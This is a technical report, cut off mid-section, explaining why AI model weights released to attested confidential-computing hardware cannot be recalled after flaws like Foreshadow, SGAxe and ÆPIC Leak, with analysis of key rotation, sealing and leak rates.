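# Why model weights released to attested hardware cannot be recalled after a hardware flaw

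## How encrypted weights are released to attested hardware

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and a description of the calculations that use them can run, alter or copy the model. Developers of proprietary models have mostly kept the weights on machines they control and sold access over a network. With confidential computing, the owner can instead send out the weights in encrypted form. The owner releases the decryption key only after the receiving machine's processor has proved, with a signature from inside the chip, that it is running approved software in an area the machine's operator cannot read.

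This depends on the processor working as designed. When researchers disclose a flaw in it, the owner can refuse to release more keys, but refusing does not show whether someone has already read the weights, and it does not recall any copies.

Owners have commercial reasons to take that risk. NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processors (GPUs) involved, points to customers who want to keep sensitive data in environments they control, rely less on metered access and predict their costs. Openly published weights would also meet those needs, but the owner would then have no secret to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and an AI developer, also cites shorter network delays and the ability to use cloud providers the owner would rather not trust.

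As an example, a model's owner delivers its 1 TB of weights to 20 customer sites. At one byte per parameter, the model has a trillion parameters, which is within the range that Pattern Labs and Anthropic gave for the biggest models of mid-2025, hundreds of billions to a few trillion. The party that owns or operates a machine is its host. Here the hosts are the customers, and the model's owner wants to hide the weights from them. Every site gets the same weights, so a thief can get them if the protection fails at any one of the 20.

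In practice, the weights have to be decrypted while the model runs, because producing an answer means doing arithmetic on their actual values. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers are still too immature for models of this size, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Each of the 20 sites must therefore hold a readable copy, and the weights are protected by controlling where that copy can exist.

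### The protected environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner and operating system. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) provide a TEE, called an enclave, for a single program. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), an early Intel paper on SGX, describes a security model in which the safety of an enclave's secrets depends only on the processor's hardware and firmware and the software inside the enclave. The components that must work correctly for the protection to hold are called the trusted computing base (TCB).

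Two newer technologies, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so an existing model server can run inside without a rewrite. The chip encrypts the memory of this confidential virtual machine under a key that the host's software never holds. The TCB is larger, however, because it includes a guest operating system. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) explains that an SGX enclave signs the proofs that TDX machines send out. A flaw in SGX can therefore damage trust in TDX.

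Large models run on GPUs, which are separate chips. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential GPU with its Hopper generation but publishes few details of how it works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how it works by intercepting traffic between the driver and an H100. The GPU cannot protect anything without a confidential virtual machine, which holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU does and has full privileges to configure it. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore also breaks the GPU's protection, even if the GPU itself is sound.

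Published accounts differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe them as encrypted there, but they measured speed and took the security guarantee as given. In a security study, Gu and colleagues write that code and data must ultimately sit in GPU memory as plaintext, behind a firewall that blocks the host's access. It is safer for an owner to assume that GPU memory holds readable weights.

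### What an attestation contains

An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which software it runs and which security updates it has. The processor signs it with a secret key held inside the chip, called the attestation key. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, lists almost exactly this case among its uses. A manufacturer wants to keep a machine-learning model secret from people who may include its own customers, so it releases the model, or a key to it, only after the device passes attestation.

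In outline, attestation on a TDX machine begins when Intel's TDX module, the software layer that isolates the virtual machines, writes a report. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, the report holds information about the guest, the platform's security version and 64 bytes that the guest can fill with any data. The signing enclave uses an authentication code to check that the report came from the same machine. It then signs the report with the attestation key and attaches certificates that link this key to Intel. The certificates establish that the platform is a genuine Intel one, but whoever reads the attestation must judge whether to trust the software on it with a secret.

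The information about software consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of what the machine loaded. In SGX the measurement is a SHA-256 hash over the enclave's code and data, their positions and their security flags, so changing a single byte gives a different value. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that the usual attestation covers only what the machine measured at launch, so two different programs started later on the same virtual machine would have identical attestations unless the designer adds something to tell them apart.

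Each component of the TCB has a security version number, which the vendor raises after fixing a vulnerability. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists the field that carries this number in a TDX attestation, next to the measurement of the TDX module. When a flaw is serious enough, Intel carries out a TCB recovery, issuing patches, new credentials and new verification data (its signed list of which versions count as current). An unpatched machine then shows its reduced security level when it attests. Intel notes that patches can change software and firmware but not the processor's logic.

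A confidential GPU produces its own attestation. NVIDIA burns a secret into the chip at manufacture, and at start-up the GPU combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier then follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root, checks with an NVIDIA server whether any have been revoked, and compares 64 measurement records in the report with a signed list of accepted values. Intel still advises attesting the CPU and GPU together, because the GPU relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data flowing between them.

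The attestation key is the most important detail for the rest of this report, because the remote owner sees only a file and a signature. Anyone who extracts the key from a chip can use an unprotected machine to sign whatever measurements and version numbers the owner wants to see. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers who compromise such keys can forge evidence.

### One release, step by step

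The sequence below broadly follows NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, with details from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Other vendors' versions differ mainly in naming.

1. The owner encrypts the 1 TB under a model key. This is a symmetric key: the same key encrypts and decrypts. For the common AES-256 cipher it is 32 bytes long. The owner also builds the image from which the virtual machine will start, records its expected measurements, and gives the model key and a release policy to a key-release service.
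2. Each host stores the ciphertext on ordinary disks. It can copy the file as often as it likes and keep it for years. This is harmless for as long as the model key stays secret.
3. The host starts the confidential virtual machine from the owner's image, and the machine measures its software as it boots. Any change to the bootloader, kernel, drivers or inference server changes the result, as NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes.
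4. The key-release service sends a nonce, an unpredictable number for this request only. A small program in the virtual machine generates a one-time key pair and collects attestations from the CPU and the GPUs, tied to the nonce.
5. The service checks the signatures and certificates, the measurements, the security version numbers and the nonce. It turns away stale evidence, unexpected firmware or guest software, disabled security features and GPUs in an unapproved state.
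6. If everything passes, the service encrypts the model key to the virtual machine's one-time public key and sends it. The host's network carries the message but the host cannot open it.
7. The virtual machine recovers the model key and decrypts the weights in its own memory. It then encrypts them again, under a session key it shares with the GPU, and places them in a staging buffer that the host can see. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them.
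8. The model starts to answer requests. Readable weights stay in GPU memory until someone shuts the machine down.

Step 6 works only if the one-time public key belongs to the machine that produced the attestation. Otherwise a dishonest host could obtain an honest attestation from a sound machine, attach its own public key and receive the model key. The remedy dates from the first SGX design, in which Anati and colleagues have the enclave put its public key and its response to the nonce into one document, hash the document and place the hash in the report before the report is signed. If the host then swaps the public key, the document's hash no longer matches the one in the report.

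The same idea works for TLS, the protocol behind encrypted web connections. During the handshake of a TLS connection the server sends a one-time public value $Y = g^y$ and keeps $y$ secret. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts into the attestation the hash

$$b = H(\text{Encode}(\text{server-role tag}, \text{group}, Y)),$$

where the group is the mathematical setting in which both sides compute. The other party calculates $b$ from its own connection, so an attestation made for a different connection fails. The argument assumes that $y$ never leaves the confidential virtual machine. If the host can read that machine's memory, the binding is still mathematically correct and protects nothing.

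The nonce shows only that the hardware signed the evidence after the service sent the request, which stops a host from replaying an old passing result. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state, or the policy for judging it, can change immediately afterwards, and that the aim is only to make the evidence recent enough. In the sequence above, the check happens once, before release, and the model may then run for months.

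Loading the weights takes very little time by comparison. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company that sells confidential computing, tested a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs under TDX. Each GPU has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight can hold the 1 TB model. Encrypted transfers ran at about 10 GB/s per GPU. If all eight load their 125 GB in parallel at that rate, the transfer takes about 12.5 seconds. They put the maximum decryption speed of one processor core at roughly 13.9 GB/s, and at that speed decrypting the full terabyte under the model key would take another 72 seconds. Disks and networks will probably slow this down, but turning the ciphertext into a complete readable copy still takes only minutes. They also found that the protection reduces a well-configured server's throughput by only about 1 to 3% when it answers requests, which helps explain why owners consider the arrangement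 practical.

### Where the key and the weights exist

| Place | Model key | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's own systems | Readable | Readable |
| Key-release service | Readable | Absent |
| Host's disks | Absent | Encrypted under the model key |
| Network between service and site | Encrypted to the one-time public key | Absent |
| Memory chips of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted by the processor | Encrypted by the processor |
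| Inside the processor, while it works on them | Readable | Readable |
| Staging buffer between CPU and GPU | Absent | Encrypted under a session key |
| GPU memory | Absent | Readable |
| Encrypted storage inside the virtual machine, if the policy allows it | Possibly, encrypted | Possibly, encrypted |

The first two rows are the owner's responsibility, and attestation does not help with them. A careless backup of the original weights would defeat the scheme even if the customer's hardware had no flaw. Security also depends on where the key-release service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare a cloud provider's key service, a service on the owner's own machine, and one inside the TEE. The cloud service is the most convenient, but someone who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without attestation. They recommend logging every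 use of the key, whichever option the owner chooses.

All the other rows describe a customer's premises, and there are 20 of those. In the memory chips and the staging buffer, only encryption protects the weights from the host. Software inside the virtual machine can read both the key and the weights unencrypted, because the processor automatically decrypts memory for it. A host that takes control of that software, or gets around the isolation, can read the weights without breaking the encryption.

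An owner could try to limit the damage from a leaked key by encrypting the weights separately for each site, with 20 model keys instead of one. A key stolen at one site would then not decrypt the copies at the others. The benefit is limited because every copy decrypts to the same model.

### Who trusts whom

The owner trusts Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA, to have designed the chips correctly, to have kept the manufacturing secrets safe and to publish honest verification data. The owner also trusts the key-release service to apply the policy, and the software in the virtual machine not to write the weights anywhere it shouldn't. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* relies on the host only to keep the machine available and launch it correctly, and the host gets neither the model key nor unencrypted weights. Confidential computing cannot stop the host from switching the power off.

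Customers also worry, because their data passes through software that the owner wrote. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says that the machines' operator cannot assume such software is harmless either. Attestation can help customers too, if they or an auditor have examined the measured code.

NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use). Both exclusions matter at the 20 sites. Whoever runs a machine room can open the case. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but not devices that others own. An owner who delivers weights to customers has chosen to rely on devices that others own.

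### Stopping future releases

Revocation means withdrawing a permission or credential so that it is no longer accepted. The vendor can revoke the certificate of a chip whose attestation key has leaked, and the owner can remove a site from the release policy. Key rotation means replacing the model key with a new one and encrypting future copies under it. In the running example, a full rotation requires re-encrypting the terabyte of weights and delivering 20 TB in total. The old key can still decrypt copies of the old ciphertext.

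Neither step necessarily shuts down a site that has already received the key. A running virtual machine has the weights in memory and needs no further key until it restarts. Even a restart may not force a new request, because a TEE can seal secrets, which means encrypting them under a key derived from the hardware so that it can store them outside and recover them later. If the owner's policy lets a site seal the model key, the site can reopen the weights without asking anyone. Anati and colleagues expected many SGX applications to go through remote attestation rarely, for instance only at enrolment, and to rely on sealed secrets after that. Their design accounts for patches by preventing software with an older security version number from unsealing what a newer version sealed. But the newer version can unseal the older data, which makes upgrades easy and also means that the secret survives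 them.

Their example of a response to a vulnerability is a service provider revoking an old authentication credential and issuing a new one. This works because a credential is useful only while a server accepts it. A stolen copy of the 1 TB weights file, however, runs on any machine large enough to hold it, without any server's acceptance, and issuing a new model to the 20 customers would not make the stolen one any worse.

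Owners will probably face this situation. Intel had counted 21 TCB recoveries by February 2026, and its *Platform Security Guidance* lists five of them in the two years up to that date. Many of the underlying flaws affect only some processors, and not all of them let a host read secrets. Suppose researchers publish one that does, and it affects the processors at all 20 sites. The owner can use its logs to work out when each site received the model key and which security versions it reported, and so when each site's exposure window began. This window is the time during which the machine could hold or obtain the weights while the flaw was exploitable. The logs don't show what the hosts did in that time, so the owner can't use them to tell whether the weights are still secret. If one of the hosts has already copied the weights, a patch, a fresh attestation or a new key won't make them secret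 again.

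## 2016–2020: What recovery after a flaw restores, and what it cannot

Intel expected flaws in parts of SGX and built in a way to recover from them. In the workshop talk *TEE*, Intel engineer Anati (2016) noted that patches cannot change a chip's circuits, but new microcode (firmware that controls how a processor carries out instructions) can work around many faults in them.

A patch alone does little for a remote owner of weights, who cannot see whether the host has installed it. A host that wants to steal the weights has good reason to keep the flawed firmware, and may control it well enough to make it report a false version number. Recovery therefore requires evidence of the update that the old firmware cannot fake.

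### Keys that change with each security update

Intel's solution is to change the machine's keys. The manufacturer permanently fuses a secret into each chip. The processor derives its working keys from this secret and the security version numbers of its firmware, so raising a version number produces different keys.

The derivation has to work in one direction only, and a chain of hashes is the simplest way to picture it. Let $k_v$ be the key for firmware version $v$, and let $N$ be the highest version the scheme allows. The chip computes $k_N$ from the fused secret and gets each lower key by hashing the one above it:

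$$k_{v-1} = H(k_v).$$

Before version 5 firmware starts, the chip hashes down to $k_5$ and gives the firmware only that value. The firmware can hash $k_5$ to get $k_4$, and keep hashing to get the older keys. To get $k_6$, it would have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. Even a host in full control of version 5 therefore cannot produce the keys of version 6. Version 6 can produce all the older keys, so patched software can still unseal older data.

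Two of the derived keys matter here, the sealing key and the provisioning key. The chip uses the provisioning key to prove to Intel's server that it is genuine, and the server then accepts an attestation key from it. A firmware update that raises the version number also changes the provisioning key, so the machine has to contact the server again and register a new attestation key. Intel can then refuse the attestation keys that machines registered before the update. The details have changed since 2016, but Intel still issues new certificates and verification data with each TCB recovery.

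AMD builds the version into the attestation key. The *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines the VCEK as a signing key unique to one chip running one TCB version. AMD's earlier SEV products relied on the chip's security processor to report its own version number, according to *TCB versioning*, documentation from the confidential-computing company enclaive. SEV-SNP instead uses hash functions to combine the version numbers with a secret fused into the chip. The chip can compute the VCEK for its current version or any lower one, as enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI* explains, but old firmware cannot sign as a newer version.

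AMD runs a server that generates a certificate for any such combination of chip and version on request. The certificate is valid for seven years and lists the version numbers of components including the bootloader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. Customers can fetch certificates for firmware that AMD has not released yet, so they can upgrade without waiting for a certificate. They can also fetch certificates for old versions, so an attestation from flawed firmware can carry a valid signature. The owner's key-release service has to reject such an attestation by comparing the version numbers with a minimum.

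Both companies' designs depend on the fused secrets staying secret. In August 2024 Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies said that he had extracted SGX's root provisioning key from a processor, and that the root sealing key was also compromised. Together these two keys form SGX's root of trust (heise online, *Intel encryption technology SGX*). Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to machines that lacked the latest mitigations and a recommended write protection. Anyone who did hold a chip's root secrets should be able to derive its keys for every current and future version, so an update would not give that chip a key the attacker lacked.

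### What a fresh attestation shows

New microcode can start fixing a flaw as soon as the host loads it, but an SGX machine's attestation does not change immediately. Intel (2021) explained in a white paper on updating running machines that an enclave is only as secure as the old microcode if it has run under that microcode or relies on anything created under it. The processor therefore reports the oldest microcode version under which any enclave has run since the machine started.

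The operator can raise the reported version without restarting the machine by shutting down every enclave until the protected memory is empty, then running a special instruction that also generates new internal keys. The enclaves can then start again and attest with the new version. Some fixes still need a machine restart because they take full effect only when the start-up firmware loads them.

Intel's reasoning also applies to model keys. Suppose a site received the model key while its processor ran version 5, which had a flaw, and later moved to version 6. Shutting down the enclave clears the key from protected memory, and version 6 protects whatever the owner sends next. But if the host read the key under version 5, it still has a copy when the restarted enclave produces a clean attestation, and the owner cannot tell from that attestation whether the key was read.

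Intel may still report a fully patched machine as needing a configuration change, for example if hyper-threading (which lets two programs share a processor core) is on. Some flaws also require changes to the enclave's own code, and Intel's verification data does not show whether the developer made them. An owner who wrote the enclave can use its measurement to check that the changes are there.

Anati compared the time before a fix to the position of a customer who must make a small down payment before an auditor has finished checking the software. The customer risks only the down payment and can withhold the rest until the fixes are in place. An owner of model weights cannot limit the risk this way, because the first release of the model key unlocks the entire terabyte.

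### Data sealed before the patch

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) explains that an enclave's sealing key depends on the platform and on either the hash of the program or the identity of its developer. If the enclave seals data to the developer's identity, a corrected version of the program can also open it. When a developer named Anand asked on Intel's forum whether unsealing old data after a firmware update required extra steps, an Intel moderator replied that the standard sealing functions already store everything needed.

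This is convenient for honest operators, but it is a problem when the sealed data is a model key. After the patch, the enclave can open the old file, reseal the model key under version 6 and delete the original. But the host controls the disk and may have kept a copy of the original, which still opens with the version 5 sealing key. If the host extracted that sealing key through the flaw, it can open the copy at any time, on any computer. If it hasn't yet, it can leave the machine unpatched and keep trying, even if the owner refuses to send further keys. A later flaw in version 6 or 7 might also expose the old sealing key, since those versions can derive it.

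TDX does not offer sealing (Kisand and Randmets, 2025, *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*). In the running example with TDX machines, the problem arises only if the owner's software adds its own encrypted storage and keeps the model key there.

### Foreshadow and SGAxe

In August 2018, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues published *Foreshadow*, an attack that broke most of SGX's protections. It exploited speculative execution, in which a processor starts executing instructions before determining whether they are needed. The researchers extracted keys from Intel's own enclaves and put the number of affected devices in the millions.

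The researchers could read all of an enclave's memory, even if the enclave was idle and its code had no bugs. This gave them sealing keys, which let them read stored data, alter it and reseal it without the enclave detecting the change. The machine's attestation key was stored on disk, encrypted under the sealing key of the Intel enclave that signs attestations, so they obtained the attestation key too. Intel's attestation service accepted the attestations they forged with it.

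*Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains that a host with a stolen attestation key can place itself between the supposed enclave and anyone sending it secrets, and read everything they send. The host does not need to run the real enclave.

An attacker with one stolen attestation key could fake any number of machines. At the time, SGX attestation used a signature scheme called EPID, which protected users' privacy by hiding which chip had signed. Verifiers could not tell the stolen key's signatures from those of sound machines until Intel revoked the key. If the 20 sites in the running example had used SGX with this scheme, a dishonest host could have obtained the model key by using an attestation key that someone had extracted from another processor, without attacking its own.

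Van Bulck and colleagues report that two teams found the flaw independently and reported it to Intel within three weeks of each other in January 2018, seven months before publication. That makes it harder to assume that nobody else knew. Van Bulck and colleagues also thought it unlikely that a victim could detect past use of the attack, because it leaves no traces in ordinary logs and a host with full privileges could probably edit the logs anyway.

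Intel released microcode updates, worked with operating-system vendors on further changes and revoked the extracted attestation keys. Two years later, *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) reported another leak, from processors that already had the earlier fixes. The researchers had told Intel about it in October 2019, and Intel planned to release microcode in June 2020 to address the root cause. Intel rated the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10.

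Members of the same team then used it for SGAxe, an attack on SGX's attestation keys. They reported on their *CacheOut* website that they had extracted such keys from a fully updated machine that Intel counted as trustworthy. To demonstrate the attack, they set up a Twitter bot that signed attestations for anyone who messaged it, so people could pass attestation without owning an SGX machine.

Intel responded to this attack too with new microcode and a TCB recovery. This recovery invalidated all previous attestation keys, including those of machines that nobody was known to have attacked. That was probably the only safe choice, because Intel could not tell which keys other people had taken. According to the website, there was no known malicious use of CacheOut or SGAxe, but the attacks leave no traces in traditional logs, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

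The recovery let updated machines use attestation again, but it could not protect secrets that hosts had already obtained. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News in June 2020, said that SGX-based copy protection was useless once an attacker had the attestation key, because "any provisioned secret can be trivially recovered." Model weights sent to a customer are provisioned secrets in the same sense.

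### Why a new model key does not protect the old copies

Let $W$ be the weights, $K$ the model key and $C$ the ciphertext that the owner delivered to the sites. Then

$$C = \text{Enc}(K, W) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Dec}(K, C) = W.$$

After a flaw becomes public, the owner chooses a new key $K'$ and delivers the weights $W$ as $C' = \text{Enc}(K', W)$. A host that knows only the old key $K$ cannot decrypt $C'$, but if it kept the old ciphertext $C$, it can recover the weights at any later time because $\text{Dec}(K, C)$ still equals $W$. A host that copied $W$ while it was readable doesn't need a key.

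The owner can ask the hosts to delete $C$ from their disks but cannot check that no backup remains.

Rotation helps if $K$ has not leaked yet. The owner can have every site load $C'$ and erase $K$ from memory and any sealed storage, and can then destroy its own copies of $K$. After that, $C$ is useless to a host that never learned $K$. But each site must erase $K$ before its host exploits the flaw, and the owner cannot confirm that this happened.

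A host can end up with the weights through three kinds of loss, which differ in what leaks and what else the host must have kept:

| What leaks | What the host also needs | What rotating the model key changes |
|---|---|---|
| The readable weights $W$ | Nothing | Nothing, because the copy already runs |
| The model key $K$ | The stored ciphertext $C$ | Nothing for $C$; only $C'$ is safe from $K$ |
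| A session key or sealing key | Recorded traffic or a saved sealed file | Nothing for the old recording or file, which may contain $K$ or $W$ |

Patching the machine or attesting it again does not change any of the entries in the last column. Those steps protect the next delivery.

### Weights compared with passwords, certificates and databases

Stolen passwords, certificates and attestation keys become useless once verifiers stop accepting them, although this doesn't undo anything the thief has already done or read. Intel could partly recover from Foreshadow and SGAxe because verifiers check with Intel before they trust an attestation key.

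Stolen weights work without any such acceptance. They lose commercial value as better models appear, but the owner has little control over when that happens, and an obsolete model can still do everything it could before.

Van Bulck and colleagues gave the example of a cryptocurrency wallet in an enclave, whose user is tricked into revealing the private key to the host. If the user notices in time, they can move the coins to a new address, where the stolen key can't reach them. The owner of a stolen model has no similar remedy, because the stolen file keeps the model's abilities.

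A database is a more favorable case. Crews (2022), in *Designing SGX Applications for Recoverability*, asked which applications suit an enclave that attackers will sometimes break, and modified an enclave-based database called EnclaveDB to limit the damage. A key-management service outside the host keeps a root key $K_N$ and gives the enclave the key for period $i$,

$$K_i = \text{SHA256}^{\,N-i}(K_N),$$

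which means the root key hashed $N-i$ times. Anyone who steals $K_i$ can hash it further to get the keys for earlier periods, but cannot get those for later ones. After a recovery, the service moves on to a later key, and new records are safe from the thief.

This works well for a database because much of its value may lie in records that do not exist yet. A finished model is delivered all at once, so it has no future records to protect. The same scheme could keep a key stolen with the current model from exposing the next one, but choosing an unrelated random key for each model would work just as well.

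### Recorded traffic and sealed files

The theft of an attestation key does not necessarily expose earlier messages. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, describe the usual exchange. The owner picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$. The enclave picks a secret number $b$ and returns $g^b$, with a signature by the attestation key over both public values and the enclave's measurement. Both sides can now compute

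$$K_s = (g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^{ab},$$

and the owner uses this session key to encrypt what it sends.

The host can record $g^a$, $g^b$ and the encrypted message, but extracting the attestation key a year later would not help it decrypt the message. That key only signed the exchange and was not used to compute $K_s$. If both sides generated fresh numbers $a$ and $b$ for this session and erased them and $K_s$ afterwards, nothing left on the machine would help either. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

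Forward secrecy protects against a host that records the session and later finds a flaw, but only if the machine was sound during the session. If the host could read the enclave's memory at the time, it could have taken $b$ or $K_s$ before the erasure. If it already had a stolen attestation key, it could have chosen $b$ itself and received the model key directly.

If the machine keeps one decryption key for years and the owner encrypts every model key to it, anyone who later steals that key can decrypt every recorded delivery. The release sequence in the running example avoids this by using a one-time key pair, provided that the virtual machine erases the private key once it has the model key.

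A host that records the traffic through the staging buffer between the processor and the GPU also holds a complete ciphertext of the model. The session key for that link would decrypt this copy, just as the model key decrypts $C$. The GPU and the virtual machine must keep the session key while they are in use, so the owner should have them replace it often and erase each old key.

Sealed files cannot have forward secrecy in this form, because the machine must be able to derive the key again to read the data after a restart. An owner can avoid the risk by forbidding sites to store the model key. A site then has to attest every time it starts the model, and it cannot restart the model while the key-release service is unreachable.

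### How slow a leak can be

One terabyte is a lot to steal through a narrow leak, and owners might take some comfort from that. The model key is only 256 bits long, however. The time needed is the size of the secret divided by the rate of the leak. At 1 bit per second, the key takes

$$\frac{256 \text{ bits}}{1 \text{ bit/s}} = 256 \text{ s},$$

or a little over four minutes. The weights are $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, and at 1 Mbit/s they take $8 \times 10^6$ seconds, or about 93 days.

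Published attacks give a sense of realistic leak rates. According to van Schaik and colleagues, the earlier ZombieLoad attack still leaked around 0.1 bytes per second on machines with Intel's countermeasure, an amount they call "troubling but insignificant". CacheOut peaked at 2.85 KiB per second.

| Leak rate | 256-bit key | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bytes/s (ZombieLoad after the countermeasure) | 5 minutes 20 seconds | About 317,000 years |
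| 1 bit/s | 4 minutes 16 seconds | About 250,000 years |
| 2.85 KiB/s (CacheOut's peak) | About 0.01 seconds | About 11 years |
| 1 Mbit/s | Less than 0.001 seconds | About 93 days |

These are lower bounds, because an attacker also has to find the right bytes and usually has to sample them many times to remove errors. In a demonstration on the *CacheOut* website, recovering an RSA key from another program took about 40 seconds of sampling and 10 seconds of computation, much longer than the peak rate suggests. *CacheOut* also reports stealing weights from a neural network built with the FANN library, so model weights were among the targets from early on.

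Once a host has the model key, the leak's low bandwidth no longer limits the theft. The host could decrypt its stored ciphertext in about 72 seconds at the single-core rate given earlier for the running example. If the key leaks at 1 bit per second, the whole theft would take less than six minutes.

An owner can make this harder by having the virtual machine erase the model key as soon as it has decrypted the weights. If loading takes two minutes, a leak of 1 bit per second yields less than half the key before the key is erased. But the host could restart the machine and collect the rest, since the service would send the same key each time. A cautious service would therefore limit how many times it releases the key to each site and treat frequent restarts as a warning sign.

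The 93-day figure also applies only if one host works alone. All 20 sites hold the same weights, so their hosts could work together, each leaking a different twentieth at 1 Mbit/s, and have the full model in under five days.

### What revocation still achieves

Recovery can still limit further exposure. If a host has been using a stolen attestation key to collect model keys, revoking the attestation key stops services that check for revocation from releasing more keys to it. If only 12 of the 20 sites have received the model when researchers disclose a flaw, the owner can withhold it from the other eight until they patch. The next model, with its own key and on repaired machines, starts without the old model's exposure.

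Recovery is also useful for the current model, because a possible theft need not have taken place. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 20 hosts independently has a 1% chance per month of exploiting the flaw while its machine remains unpatched. The chance that at least one has taken the weights after $m$ months is

$$1 - 0.99^{20m}.$$

This comes to about 18% after one month and 91% after a year. Patching all the sites after a month would not reduce the 18%, but it would prevent most of the later increase. The owner would never learn which case had occurred. Nobody knows the true monthly figure.

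Each host's chance of extracting the weights could be lower than this estimate, because Van Bulck and colleagues found that seemingly insignificant changes could decide whether their attack succeeded, and most customers have contracts and reputations to lose. It could also be higher. Kisand and Randmets warn that automated tools for exploiting such vulnerabilities are already in circulation, so a host may not need to be an expert. The hosts' chances are also not independent, since a working tool that reaches one host can reach the others.

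An owner who learns of a serious flaw can reasonably restore service to patched sites while planning as if someone else might have the old weights. For example, it would be unwise to put a new secret into an updated model on the assumption that nobody can compare the two versions. The longer unpatched machines keep passing attestation, the more the owner's risk grows, and Intel allows a grace period before its default verification data marks them as out of date.

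## 2022: Secret Network and PowerDVD lose secrets held in enclaves

The closest documented precedent for releasing model weights to many sites is two commercial products that relied on SGX. Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private, and PowerDVD is a program that plays films on PCs. Both sent a valuable secret to any machine that passed attestation. In November 2022, university researchers announced that they had obtained both secrets through hardware flaws that were already public. *SoK: SGX.Fail* (2024), by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, describes the work, as does its companion website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*.

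### One seed for every node

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of. Anyone can read every transaction on most blockchains, but Secret Network's users encrypt their transactions, and the nodes process them inside SGX enclaves so that node operators cannot read them. In early October 2022 the network's tokens had a total market value of about $150 million.

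Every node had to process the same transactions and reach the same result, so all the enclaves needed the same keys. They derived these keys from the consensus seed, a random 32-byte number. One derived key decrypted users' messages, and another decrypted the stored state, such as account balances. The seed had not changed since the network began.

A new node obtained the seed much as a customer site obtains the model key in the running example. Its enclave generated a key pair, and the node published the public key on the blockchain with an attestation that Intel's service had checked. Existing nodes compared the enclave's measurement with their own, encrypted the seed to the new public key and published the result. The new enclave decrypted the seed and sealed it on disk, so the node did not have to attest again after every restart or upgrade.

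Anyone could join the network and receive the seed. Proposing new blocks required a stake of about $35,100, but running a node that only followed the chain required none. In *SGX.Fail*, a 2023 talk about the study, Genkin and Garman put the cost of registering at less than one dollar.

### Extracting the seed from a node

The researchers used a flaw called ÆPIC Leak. In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022) compare it to an uninitialized memory read inside the processor. Each core has an interrupt controller, and software reads its registers as if they were ordinary memory. Only the first 4 bytes of every 16 have a defined meaning. On affected chips, a program that read the other 12 got leftover data from a queue between two of the processor's caches, and some of that data came from enclaves. ÆPIC Leak returned secrets directly, so countermeasures against Foreshadow and similar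 earlier attacks, which had to infer secrets from side effects of speculative execution, did not stop it.

Reading these registers requires administrator rights. The flaw therefore posed little risk to most computer users, but SGX is supposed to keep secrets from administrators too. Borrello and colleagues leaked enclave memory at 334.8 bytes per second with a success rate of 92.2%. The enclave did not have to be running, because the operating system could push the enclave's data through the caches by repeatedly swapping its memory pages out and back in.

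Secret Network's community believed the flaw did not affect the network, because its documentation required a server feature that was missing from the processors in the ÆPIC Leak paper. The documentation was wrong. The network also accepted machines that were not servers, and some server chips share their design with desktop chips. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues bought an HPE server with a vulnerable Xeon processor and registered it as a node. Intel's attestation service rated the server as trusted even though it ran old microcode.

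Their node now held the seed in a sealed file, encrypted under a 128-bit AES key. They ran the node's own code for opening the file and halted the enclave just after it had expanded this key. AES expands its key into a series of round keys, each computed from the one before, so one complete round key is enough to recover the original. ÆPIC Leak gave the researchers only some of the bytes, but they calculated the missing ones from the relationships between round keys. They didn't know which of ten round keys they had reconstructed, so they tried all ten. Only the right key passes the encryption's integrity check, so they could identify it and open the file.

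The researchers extracted the server's attestation key by a similar method. They thought an attacker with such a key could run an entire Secret Network node outside SGX.

### Why the seed opened past transactions

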